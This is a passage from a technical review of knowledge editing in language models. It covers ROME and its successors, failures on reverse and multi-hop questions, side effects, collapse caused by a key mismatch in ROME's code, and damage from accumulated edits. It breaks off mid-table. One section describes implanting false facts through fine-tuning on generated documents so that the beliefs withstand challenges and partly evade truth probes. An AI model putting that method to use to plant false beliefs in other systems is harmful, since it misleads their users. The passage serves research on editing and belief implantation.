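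*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) measured the effect in LLaDA, a diffusion model that reads text in both directions, so it can form a key at either end of a fact. With an ordinary edit at the subject, at most 8% of the change reached the reverse question on average, and accuracy on such questions stayed at about 22%, the same as before the edit. Adding a second key and value for the reverse direction raised the share to 56% and accuracy to 42%. Fitting both directions to many partly masked versions of the statement raised accuracy to 63%. Editing methods for left-to-right models gain less than three points on the same test. In those models too, the reverse fact probably needs its own edit, with Sunak as the subject.

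Ordinary training has a similar weakness, known as the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". So an edited model's failure to answer the reverse question is not by itself evidence that the edited fact differs from one learned in ordinary training.

Two-step questions fail for a different reason, since "Who is married to the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" does contain the edited subject. To answer without writing out its reasoning, the model has to identify "Sunak" in its earlier layers and look up his wife in later ones. Suppose instead that an edit at layer 5 had changed who Sunak is married to. If the model identifies "Sunak" only at layer 10, the edited layer has already run.

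*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in GPT-J, whether ROME edits worked better at layer 5 or layer 20 depended on which fact in a two-step question was edited. When ROME edited the first fact, two-step accuracy was 28.3% for edits at layer 5 and 3.3% at layer 20. When it edited the second fact, accuracy was 3.9% at layer 5 and 10.0% at layer 20. The second result is stronger evidence because edits at layer 20 did much worse on single questions, where the model gave the new answer to 28.1% of reworded questions, against 79.7% for layer 5.

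Writing the same fact into six layers at once raised the average over both kinds of question from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain came from edits to the second fact, where accuracy rose to 39.8%. The right final answer to those questions is the edit's new answer, so a model that gives the new answer too readily will also score well. For edits to the first fact, where this can't happen, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. The neighbourhood score on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, which also suggests that the model was giving the new answer almost everywhere.

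### How edits spread through linked facts

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences of edits on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o arrange facts from biology, economics, history and physics in a hierarchy, from broad root concepts such as the DNA double helix down to leaf facts such as the year of its discovery. They then applied AlphaEdit at each level in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. They tested the models with four-choice questions about the edited fact, its reverse and its neighbours. For comparison, they set up an unlearning method, ReLearn, to replace facts as well.

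They conclude that editing tends to spread too far and unlearning not far enough. In the models' answers to open questions, GPT-4o detected unwanted changes to related facts in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning, and contradictions in 30% and 12%, respectively. Answers to direct questions changed while answers to reverse questions stayed stable, as one would expect if the edit acts mainly at the subject's key.

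The finer conclusions are doubtful. The plotted accuracies for the three levels lie between about 20% and 24%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-choice question. This doesn't fit the text's claim that edits to leaf facts can reach near-perfect accuracy. The paper also contradicts itself on where edits spread too far, naming the higher levels in its introduction and the lower ones in its results.

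### Is there always a right answer?

These tests assume that we know what should follow from an edit, but *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that we often don't. Philosophers have long studied belief revision, or how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, but they haven't agreed on a general answer. One difficulty is that new information can fit several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to ours, but it is often unclear which one that is.

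Another difficulty is that an edit supplies only a prompt and an answer, with no source, evidence or explanation. The edit from Johnson to Sunak leaves out whether Johnson resigned or lost an election, and that Liz Truss held the office for about seven weeks in between. The problem is worse with false facts. An edit that changes the moon's composition to cheese leaves open whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock. If an edited model gives an odd answer to such a question, we can't say that the edit failed.

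Still, some consequences are clear enough to test. If Sunak is prime minister and Murty is his wife, then the prime minister's wife is Murty, however Sunak came to office. For real changes, we can also look up what else changed. Most of MQuAKE seems to me to test consequences this clear, and Hase and colleagues themselves distinguish consequences that are certain from those that are only probable.

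But it is easy to count something as a consequence when it doesn't follow from the new fact. One RippleEdits rule gives a person the same mother as a new sibling, which ignores half-siblings. The same paper, illustrating another criterion, says that giving the musician Prince a new sibling should *not* change his mother. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand, but only for grammar and for whether the answer was the right type of thing. In *EchoEdit*, Shi, Huang and colleagues use an external graph to work out what an edit affects. In one example, they correct Obama's birthplace from Kenya to Hawaii, and their rule also replaces Kenyan citizenship with American. Birth in Hawaii makes someone American, but it doesn't rule out a second citizenship.

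Hase and colleagues tried to get around the problem by building a small world with exact answers. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences in which some facts depend on others, such as a person's occupation on their university, and trained a model with 83 million weights on them. They then computed what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit:

P(occupation) = sum over universities of P(occupation | university) × P(university).

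Suppose that after an edit, the model gives a 95% probability that a person attended a different university, and 60% of that university's students in this world are politicians. The model should then give a probability of at least 57% that the person is a politician.

After a rank-one LoRA edit to the W_proj matrices, the model gave the new answer to the edited prompt every time. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, accuracy on that question fell from 97% to 1%.

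The 1% figure is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because it depends on a debatable standard. In one case, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates studied, and the ideal reasoner concluded that she was probably a politician instead of a Hollywood producer. Its formula uses only her university and ignores the sentences that stated her occupation directly. Someone who knew she was a producer and then learned that she had gone to a different university would hardly change their mind about her job. The model was also poor at logic before any edit, so its failure to accept related true-or-false statements is weak evidence about editing.

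### Training on documents that assert the fact

If a bare fact leaves too much open, the training documents can supply the missing context. Slocum and colleagues start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true, including the fact's background and implications. A language model then writes 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, for about $80 per fact. They fine-tune the target model with LoRA on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

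One study compared training on documents with prompting and AlphaEdit on 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Both the models trained on documents and the prompted models mostly used the false fact in such tasks. AlphaEdit often installed one aspect of a fact without the rest.

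Researchers tested robustness by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often gave in, while models trained on documents about it mostly held to it and sometimes argued back. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to adopt whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave in to repeated challenges more easily than one trained on documents.

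Longer reasoning didn't weaken the implanted facts either. Qwen3-32B mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The reasoning model that Ren and colleagues edited did the opposite, considering Dagobert and then rejecting him.

Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. The classifiers mostly labelled the implanted facts true and the original ones false. A stricter classifier, trained on vectors from a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted, could still pick out most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the false facts, since the classifier may have detected quirks of the documents.

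Whether a model treated an implausible fact as true depended on the task. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. How likely the model was to give a false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests, a much stronger link than Ge and colleagues found for ROME.

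The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit because it needs facts in the form of a subject and an object. Slocum and colleagues had to split each description into single sentences, and some, such as one about the exact margin of a vote, fitted the format badly. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each sentence didn't consistently improve its results.

Variety in the documents mattered more than their number. With 40,000 documents in each case, rewordings of one description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on indirect ones. The size of the weight change mattered less. A rank-one LoRA update did poorly after one pass through the documents but implanted facts strongly after ten. This is still a larger change than a ROME edit, because LoRA usually updates many matrices. But the result suggests that low rank isn't what keeps an edit from spreading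 to related facts, and that computing the edit from only a few prompts matters more.

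## What else does a single edit change?

An edit should leave most of what a model has learned unchanged, including facts that are close to the edited one but don't depend on it. For example, an edit that changes the president of the United States shouldn't change the model's answers about the country's capital, currency or language (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, 2026).

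### Facts about the same subject

ROME's key doesn't depend on the relation, so editing one fact about a subject can also change the model's answers about any other fact about that subject. In the overfitting tests, the edited model often got such facts wrong.

The full damage from an edit is hard to measure in a pretrained model, because nobody has a complete list of the facts the model has learned. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They generated random graphs of 200 entities and 50 relations, and trained small models with 6, 12 or 24 layers until the models answered about 99% of the facts correctly. Each ROME edit then linked a subject to an entirely new object.

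After an edit, the models still gave the right answer to only 17% to 57% of the other questions about the same subject. They kept over 99% of facts with the same relation but a different subject.

Takahashi and colleagues explain this by how strongly the update acts on each group of facts. In one 6-layer model, its average strength was 19.2 on facts about the same subject and 3.8 on facts with the same relation. But in one 24-layer model the two strengths were closer, at 5.9 and 4.7, and only 17% of the same-subject facts survived, compared with 99.8% of the same-relation facts. Strength must therefore be only part of the explanation, and the direction of the change probably matters too.

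In all six models, facts about the edited subject broke more often when their relation resembled the edited one. Takahashi and colleagues also found that broken facts had more "distorted" representations, meaning that the final vector moved further relative to how far the subject's vector moved. This second finding is close to circular because the subject's vector moves by the same amount for every fact about that subject, so the measure only shows that answers changed more often where the final vector moved more.

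Edits to subjects with more links did more damage overall. In graphs where a few entities had most of the links, as in real data, the rank correlation between a subject's number of links and the accuracy lost was 0.82 to 0.94. This is partly because subjects with more links have more facts to damage, so an edit that ruins half of a subject's facts ruins a larger number of them.

### Other correct answers to the same question

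Many questions have several correct answers, and an edit may be meant to add one without removing the rest. When China hosted the Winter Olympics, for instance, France and South Korea did not stop being former hosts. Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, built a test set of 1,962 invented additions and 993 real ones. They measure how far an edit harms the existing correct answers with

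forgetting = 1 − (1 − r) × min(1, c).

Here r is the share of correct answers that have become less probable than the most probable false answer, weighted slightly toward probable answers. The factor c is the average probability of the correct answers after the edit divided by their average before. A matching noise score covers false answers that have become more probable than a correct one. Ma and colleagues selected the answers so that both scores are zero before the edit.

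After ROME edits to LLaMA-2 7B, forgetting was 93.1% and noise was 82.5% when the false answers were related to the new one. With random false answers, forgetting was 83.8% and noise was 52.3%. Adding real facts to GPT-J did less harm, with 60.5% forgetting and 38.7% noise for related false answers.

A model can have a forgetting score of 93% without losing 93% of the answers. ROME's search targets a probability of about 95% for the new answer, and at 95%, all other answers together have at most 5%. Suppose the existing correct answers had a combined probability of 40% before the edit. Then c can be at most 0.125 and forgetting must be at least 87.5%, even if every correct answer is still more probable than every false one. The noise score is better evidence of damage, because raising the new answer's probability doesn't by itself make false answers more probable than correct ones.

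Ma and colleagues reduced the damage by adding terms to the editor's loss. These terms keep correct answers more probable than false ones by a margin, and penalise any fall in the probability of correct answers or rise in that of false ones. With LLaMA-2 7B, this lowered ROME's forgetting to 43.1% and noise to 20.1%, and every edit still passed the efficacy test. That test only requires the new answer to be more probable than the least probable old answer. Giving ROME all the correct answers as targets, without the extra terms, left noise at 64.9%.

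### Why random questions miss this damage

The ROME edits that gave 93.1% forgetting in LLaMA-2 scored 94.4% on locality. Locality questions usually concern other subjects, and the edit hardly acts on most of their keys. If an edit ruined half the facts about one subject in a collection of 10,000 subjects, only about one random question in 10,000 would concern that subject, so the locality score could miss the damage.

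The scoring can also hide damage. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the edit adds the iPhone 15 to Apple's products, and the locality question is which company developed Windows. The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "Microsoft" than to "iPhone 15", which it could easily do even if the edit had changed a lot.

Questions about similar subjects are a harder test. CounterFact includes such questions as neighbourhood prompts, and ROME lowered the score on them only slightly, although a few pairs of subjects may interfere with each other much more. Similar names are another risk. In the LoRA experiments on popular facts, Zhang and colleagues compared the name of each edited entity with those of entities up to five links away. When the names were nearly identical, 63.5% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with about 35% when the names had little in common.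 But near-identical names made up less than 1% of about 139,000 pairs, so they account for few of the errors. These rates come from training on hundreds of questions per update and don't carry over to a ROME edit.

### Edits that wreck the whole model

In rare cases, a single edit leaves a model unable to write coherent text. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened to GPT-J after a ROME edit meant to add the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

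To find such cases without running full benchmarks after every edit, they used perplexity, which is

exp( average of −log p(each token of a text, given the tokens before it) ).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The three unedited models had perplexities of 37 to 68 on a sample of ordinary English sentences. Yang and colleagues counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse, after checking that benchmark scores fell as perplexity rose.

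One study tested four editors on CounterFact and zsRE, restoring the model after each edit. Only ROME on CounterFact caused collapse, in 77 cases with GPT-2 XL, 85 with GPT-J and 21 with Llama-2-7B. Each count is less than 0.4% of the 21,919 records, which may be why the problem had not shown up in average scores. A fifth editor, based on knowledge neurons, often caused collapse in a smaller test.

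In the two GPT models, the subject in these cases was nearly always a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "France" in "France is a part of the", where the new answer was "FIFA". In Llama-2, most subjects ended with a full stop, like "Bandai Co., Ltd."

Locality scores did not help find these cases. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the manufacturer of Apple's Motion software to Microsoft, raised perplexity to 6,275 but received a perfect locality score. Another, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left perplexity at 68. Perplexity is useful for detecting breakdowns like the first, but it would barely change if an edit damaged only the facts about one university.

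Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the same failures while applying many edits in a row, and called the edits that caused them disabling edits. A disabling edit wrecked the model even when it was the first edit applied. Disabling edits also moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, an average distance of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 8.2 × 10⁻⁷.

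### Two keys in one formula

Nothing in ROME's derivation explains such large updates. The published formula uses the subject's averaged key, k*, throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the original code computed something else:

W′ − W = (v* − Wk_plain)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk_plain).

Here k_plain is the key from the edited prompt without any prefix. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same inconsistency.

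In the published formula, the denominator is (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. It measures the length of k* after whitening, so it can't be close to zero for an ordinary key. In the code, the denominator uses two different keys, and it can be tiny if they are nearly at right angles after whitening. Dividing by such a small number makes the whole update very large.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows the effect. There, W was the identity, k* was (1, 1), v* was (1, 3), and C⁻¹k* was (1, 0.25), so the denominator was 1.25. Suppose the plain key is (1, −3.9).

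- The denominator becomes 1 − 0.975 = 0.025, fifty times smaller.
- The gap v* − Wk_plain is (0, 6.9), and dividing it by 0.025 gives (0, 276).
- The update has the rows (0, 0) and (276, 69).

At the plain key, the edited matrix returns exactly the intended (1, 3). But at the averaged key (1, 1) it returns (1, 346), and at the common key (0, 1) it returns (0, 70), where the correct formula gives (0, 1.4). The layer would therefore pass on huge values for nearly every token.

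The two keys are usually similar enough for the code to work. They differ when the subject is the first token, because the first token in a GPT model can receive information only from itself, and its internal vectors are unlike those of later tokens. Yang and colleagues found the same unusual vectors for first tokens in ordinary prompts. When they put random text before the prompts that had caused collapse, the subjects' keys looked normal. Llama models insert a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject is never first. Removing that marker made the Llama models collapse too.

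The table collects Yang and colleagues' results for the collapse cases. The repaired version of ROME uses the averaged key throughout. The success rates appear to come from the top-answer test.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average denominator, ordinary edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Average denominator, collapse cases | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity before editing | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
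| Worst perplexity, original code | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| Worst perplexity, repaired code | 70.7 | 51.8 | 33.2 |
| Success on the edited prompt, repaired code | 5.2% | 30.6% | 18.7% |
| The same, with random text before the prompt | 100% | 100% | 91.3% |

The denominators explain the size of the damage. In the two GPT models, the numerator was also up to twice as large as usual, and the average numerators and denominators together imply an update about 500 times the normal size, close to the ratio of 400 that Gupta and colleagues measured directly.

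These results show that the collapse came from the code, not from rank-one editing itself. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues found that the repair, which uses averaged keys throughout, lowered efficacy slightly, from 99.9% to 99.7%, but raised the paraphrase score from 96.3% to 99.1% and the neighbourhood score from 75.8% to 80.6%. Using the plain key throughout also prevented the oversized updates, so consistency matters more than which key the editor uses.

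However, the repair doesn't make the difficult edits work. It writes the new value at the averaged key, but when the subject comes first in the prompt, the model looks up a very different key. If the correct denominator for these GPT-2 XL cases is around 9.6, as for ordinary edits, the plain key receives only about 0.04/9.6, or 0.4%, of the change. Putting random text before the prompt brings the two keys together again, but someone who types "France is a part of the" won't know to add it. Even with the extra text, the new answer appeared on only 17% to 33% of rewordings. Yang and colleagues also left the Llama-2 cases unexplained, noting that the same 21 edits don't harm other models. The repair also addresses only collapse from one edit, not the damage that builds up over many.

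### Uncertainty around the edited fact

An edit can pass the usual tests and leave perplexity normal but still make the model's answers less stable. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that made a Llama model say that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. The edit received perfect scores for success and locality. Before the edit, when asked whether Thompson's teammate Steph Curry had ever changed teams, the model correctly said no. Afterward, it answered the same question by saying that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors.

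To measure such instability, they reword a question several times and sample several replies to each wording. One component of uncertainty is how much the replies to the same wording differ, and the other is how much the meaning shifts between wordings. They average the two to get U, and report

growth = (U after the edit − U before it) / U before it.

Across three models and three test sets, single edits with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit increased uncertainty in every combination tested, by 12% to 86%.

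They compared this measure with human ratings, from 0 to 5, on 20 edited questions and related ones. Averaged over the three kinds of question, ratings fell by 0.43 points after AlphaEdit, 0.68 after MEMIT and 0.60 after ROME, while uncertainty grew by 35%, 43% and 54%, respectively. The two measures rank the editors in the same order only if the fall in ratings is taken as a share of the starting score, and three editors are too few to establish a correlation. The starting scores should also be the same for all three editors if the questions and the unedited model were the same, but the average rating for the edited questions was 3.90 before AlphaEdit and 3.05 before ROME.

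The results for IKE, another editor in the study, are a bigger problem for the interpretation. IKE puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt without changing the weights, although Gu and colleagues list it among methods that update parameters. It increased uncertainty by 16% to 79%, about as much as the editors that change weights. At least part of the increase may therefore come from the conflict between the new fact and everything else the model has learned, rather than from damage to the weights. A comparison with edits that restate a fact the model has already learned would help separate these two causes.

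A matrix can change its output at one key and keep it fixed at any number of others, as long as the edited key isn't a linear combination of those others. Gu and colleagues' conclusion that even a limited set of protected keys conflicts with a least-squares edit, unless they all point in the same direction as the edited key, is therefore too strong. They also argue more broadly that these edits cannot in general protect other facts. This is right if "other facts" means every key the layer will ever receive, since there are far more keys than dimensions.

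In their experiments, adding a penalty for overlap between the edit and the keys of five protected entities slowed ROME's search, and with a strong enough penalty the search failed to finish within 1,000 steps. They also removed the term in ROME's loss that guards against essence drift, and on zsRE both edit success and locality changed by about 0.1 points or less. Either that term has little effect in a single edit, or these scores don't measure its effect.

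### Testing with altered embeddings

All these tests need someone to write the questions. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead generate test inputs by adding random noise to the embeddings of a CounterFact prompt's subject, its relation or all its tokens. Each noisy prompt stands for some unnamed fact near the original. The researchers run it through the model before and after editing and compare the two final vectors by cosine similarity, where 100 means that the direction hasn't changed.

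In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored 99.6% on efficacy but only 67.7 on this measure of stability. In GPT-J, its stability score was 87.1. Both models had gone through 1,000 rounds of editing, so these scores don't measure the effect of a single edit, although the same measure would work just as well after one.

It is also unclear what score a good edit should get. A slightly noisy version of "Space Needle" may still mean the Space Needle to the model, and then the answer should change to "Paris". The measure would count that change as damage, so it partly penalises edits for generalising. Adding a loss term to keep the model's predictions on noisy prompts constant raised stability by only one or two points, but in LLaMA3-8B it also raised the ordinary neighbourhood score from 77.2% to 80.0%. The neighbourhood result is easier to interpret because its prompts have known correct answers.

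### Distorted maps of related entities

Language models often represent related things with internal vectors that form a recognisable shape. The vectors for the months, for instance, lie roughly in a ring. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposed that an edit harms the model's recall of other facts by deforming such shapes.

They built an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders. Its relations are of the form "two steps clockwise in the first circle", and a two-layer model trained on random walks through this world learned them almost perfectly. Its vectors formed rings as well. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to move an entity's neighbour to a false position and measured the distortion

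R = (size of the change in all distances between pairs of entities) / (size of the original distances).

The damage depended on how far the new answer was from the original. Moving the answer by one step lowered accuracy on facts from another circle by about 2 percentage points, with R at 1.8. Accuracy fell by 67 points for a two-step move, with R at about 21, and by about 75 points for moves of three or four steps. Even edits that corrected one of the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across these corrective edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

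This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove that the distortion causes the loss. A more distant answer probably also needs a larger weight change, which could cause both the distortion and the loss. Nishi and colleagues call the evidence for a causal link compelling but don't claim to have formally proved it.

The result also seems to contradict the other synthetic study, in which facts about different subjects almost always survived an edit. The design of the two worlds may explain the difference. Takahashi and colleagues linked their entities at random, so an edit had no common shape to deform. In Nishi and colleagues' world, every entity belongs to the same three circles. Real knowledge probably includes both orderly sets, like the months, and many facts that have little to do with one another.

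Losses of this size are not typical of pretrained models. Yang and colleagues tested 1,000 ordinary single edits to GPT-2 XL with ROME's original code, and the worst perplexity they recorded was 74, compared with 69 before editing. Nishi and colleagues saw the ring of months deform and reasoning scores fall in Llama 3 8B Instruct, but they made 36 edits about the months, using MEMIT in batches of four. The effects were larger when the false answers were further from the true ones.

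## What happens when edits accumulate?

In most of the results so far, researchers restored the model's original weights after every edit. Keeping a model up to date would instead mean applying each edit on top of the previous ones. Each new edit then has to work on weights that have already changed, without undoing the answers that earlier edits introduced.

Gupta and colleagues found that repeated ROME edits damage a model in two stages. They applied 1,000 CounterFact edits in a row to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, using four different sets of facts. At first, nearly every new edit passed the preference test, but the neighbourhood score fell, the models slowly lost earlier edits, and their scores on ordinary language tasks gradually declined. Then, somewhere between edit 100 and edit 1,000, a single edit broke the model. The inconsistent keys in ROME's code explain this sudden failure but not the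 slow losses before it.

### Overlapping keys

An edit changes a layer's output for every key that overlaps with the edited key, including the keys of earlier edits. Suppose a layer outputs a single number, wᵀk, and the model answers "Paris" if the number is positive and "London" if it is negative. Two facts have the keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and we want an output of +1 for the first and −1 for the second. We leave out ROME's correction for common keys.

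- Starting from w = (0, 0), the first edit gives w = (1, 0). The first fact now has the output +1, but the second has +0.8.
- The second edit has to lower the second output by 1.8, which gives w = (−0.44, −1.08). The second fact now has −1, but the first has fallen to −0.44, so the model answers "London" for both.

Only the weights (1, −3) satisfy both edits. Their length is 3.2, compared with 1.2 after the two separate steps, so keeping both facts requires larger weights.

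Real keys seldom overlap this much, but small effects add up. Suppose each later edit shifts an earlier fact's margin by 0.03. If every shift lowers the margin, a margin of +3 falls to zero after 100 edits. If the shifts have random signs, the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of edits, so it takes about 10,000 edits to shift the margin by 3.

Edits that write similar outputs are more likely to push in the same direction. Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, computed the vectors that MEMIT would write for 500 facts in Llama-2 7B and found substantial similarity between them. The similarity was lower when they computed the vectors from the MLP's output alone instead of the layer's whole hidden state. They also set 80% of the entries in MEMIT's updates to zero without lowering the editing scores, so much of each update may add interference without helping to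 edit its own fact.

### Growing weights

Li and Chu also tracked the length of the edited matrix.

| Edits so far | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.1 | 116.6 |
| 10 | 118.3 | 116.9 |
| 50 | 142.6 | 118.3 |
| 100 | 269.5 | 121.7 |
| 500 | – | 6,307 |
| 1,000 | – | 9,291 |

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain this growth as a feedback loop. Without the correction for common keys, an edit adds (v_new − v_old)kᵀ/‖k‖² to the matrix W, where v_old = Wk. Expanding the square gives

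‖W_after‖² = ‖W_before‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖².

The matrix's length, ‖W‖, grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. Liu and colleagues measured the lengths of both values during editing and found that each rises roughly in line with ‖W‖², with the new value rising faster. This makes sense because the search for a new value starts from the layer's current output, which is already larger in an edited model. Each edit therefore multiplies ‖W‖² by a factor slightly above one. If ‖W‖² grew by 1% per edit, ‖W‖ would double after about 139 edits.

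In Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the length rose almost in a straight line under MEMIT, as exponential growth requires. Li and Chu's figures fit exponential growth less well: MEMIT's matrix grew by 4% over the first 100 edits, 52-fold over the next 400, and 1.5-fold over the last 500. There may well be a feedback loop, but its rate doesn't seem to be constant.

### Drifting hidden states

Larger outputs from the edited layer change what every later layer receives. Liu and colleagues compared hidden vectors for 1,000 factual prompts unrelated to the edits. After 100 MEMIT edits the vectors had shifted and spread out, and after 500 the change was much larger. The later layers then process inputs unlike any they received in training.

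Drift also harms earlier edits directly when an editor changes several layers. ROME changes only one layer, and its keys stay the same because they come from earlier, unedited layers. MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several, so a new edit to layer 4 alters the keys at layers 5 to 8. A value that an earlier edit stored at layer 8 is then matched to a slightly outdated key. Both methods also rely on key statistics from the unedited model, which describe the edited model less accurately as edits accumulate.

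### The theory of weak directions

Ren and colleagues propose a more general reason why small edits do so much harm. They collect a layer's hidden vectors for n inputs, subtract the mean, and use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the vectors vary. Each direction u has a singular value σ, and the typical size of the vectors along it is σ/√n. If an edit moves a hidden vector by c along that direction, the relative change is

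R = |c| / (σ/√n) = √n |c| / σ.

At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100,000 inputs, the largest singular value is 504.9 and the smallest is 0.00012. The typical size of the signal is therefore about 1.6 along the strongest direction and 0.0000004 along the weakest. A shift of 0.01 is 0.6% of the first size but about 26,000 times the second. If every edit pushes in the same direction, R also grows in proportion to the number of edits.

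The formula for R is a definition, so the theory depends on its assumptions. One is dimensional collapse, which means that the signal is extremely weak in some directions. The smallest values are tiny, which supports this, but "collapse" overstates it for the middle layers, where the effective number of dimensions is still 76% to 80% of the full 4,096. It falls to 25% only in the last layer. Ren and colleagues also assume that a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the strongest directions stay the same as edits accumulate. These directions changed little for a while. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the ten strongest still matched the originals with a cosine of 0.97. With ROME, the cosine was 0.97 after ten edits and 0.27 after twenty.

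To test whether R was related to actual failures, they computed its rank correlation with four scores over a run of edits. A negative correlation means that larger relative changes went with worse scores. Portability covers aliases, reversed relations and other consequences of the edit.

| Score | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.86 | −0.96 | −0.77 | −0.20 |
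| Generalisation | −0.86 | −0.42 | −0.08 | +0.64 |
| Locality | −0.91 | −0.73 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86 | −0.81 | −0.66 | +0.35 |

All of ROME's correlations are statistically significant, as are three of MEMIT's and one of WISE's, but none of AlphaEdit's are. The reported p-values imply only nine checkpoints per method. More importantly, R rises with the number of edits while the scores fall, so anything else that grows with editing, such as the norm of the weight matrix, would show a similar correlation with the scores.

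The results for single edits fit the theory less well. One edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit raised R above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although a model usually works normally after one edit. MEND raised R above 1 in at most 14 of 4,096 directions, yet it fails early in sequential editing, while AlphaEdit lasts longest.

The measurements may be wrong. The average shift in the hidden vectors was the same to two decimal places for all three methods at layers 10 to 30, for example 2.64 at layer 15 and 9.00 at layer 30. Three different updates are unlikely to produce identical shifts, so the figures may reflect something other than the edits, such as a mismatch between the inputs compared before and after. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and say that a large R indicates a risk but doesn't prove that the model will fail.

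### Long runs and the retrieval baseline

Ren and colleagues' editing results don't depend on the theory. They applied all the edits in a zsRE test set to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the model's free-form answers. ROME and MEND scored nearly zero on every measure. AlphaEdit reached 69.49% reliability and 55.50% generalisation, but only 8.38% locality and 8.58% portability. SCR, the baseline that looks up the new fact and puts it in the prompt, beat every method that changes weights. The table shows results after sequential editing of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

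| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Editing did less damage than the locality scores suggest, because the unedited model scores only 15.5%. AlphaEdit cut that score by about half. The baseline for its 8.38% on Llama-3.1 is probably also well below 100%. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit barely changed the reasoning model's scores on mathematics, while ROME reduced them almost to zero.

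Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, also found that retrieval scored higher than weight editing. On RippleEdits, putting the fact in the prompt scored 39.6% with GPT-J and 43.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, while AlphaEdit scored 14.1% and 16.8%. These were single edits, so accumulated damage can't explain the difference.

Singh also shows that common tests are lenient on systems that store facts outside the model. Such a system has to determine whether a stored fact applies to a question, but none of the 1,689 questions from CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE required ignoring the stored facts, so always using them would not lower its score. RippleEdits does include questions about the same subject that the edit shouldn't affect, and retrieval still performed best there.

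### Why do the results disagree?

Suresh and Hariharan repeated AlphaEdit's original experiments in batches of 100, matched its main scores after 2,000 edits, and then continued editing. The table shows the share of all edits made up to each point that passed the preference test on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
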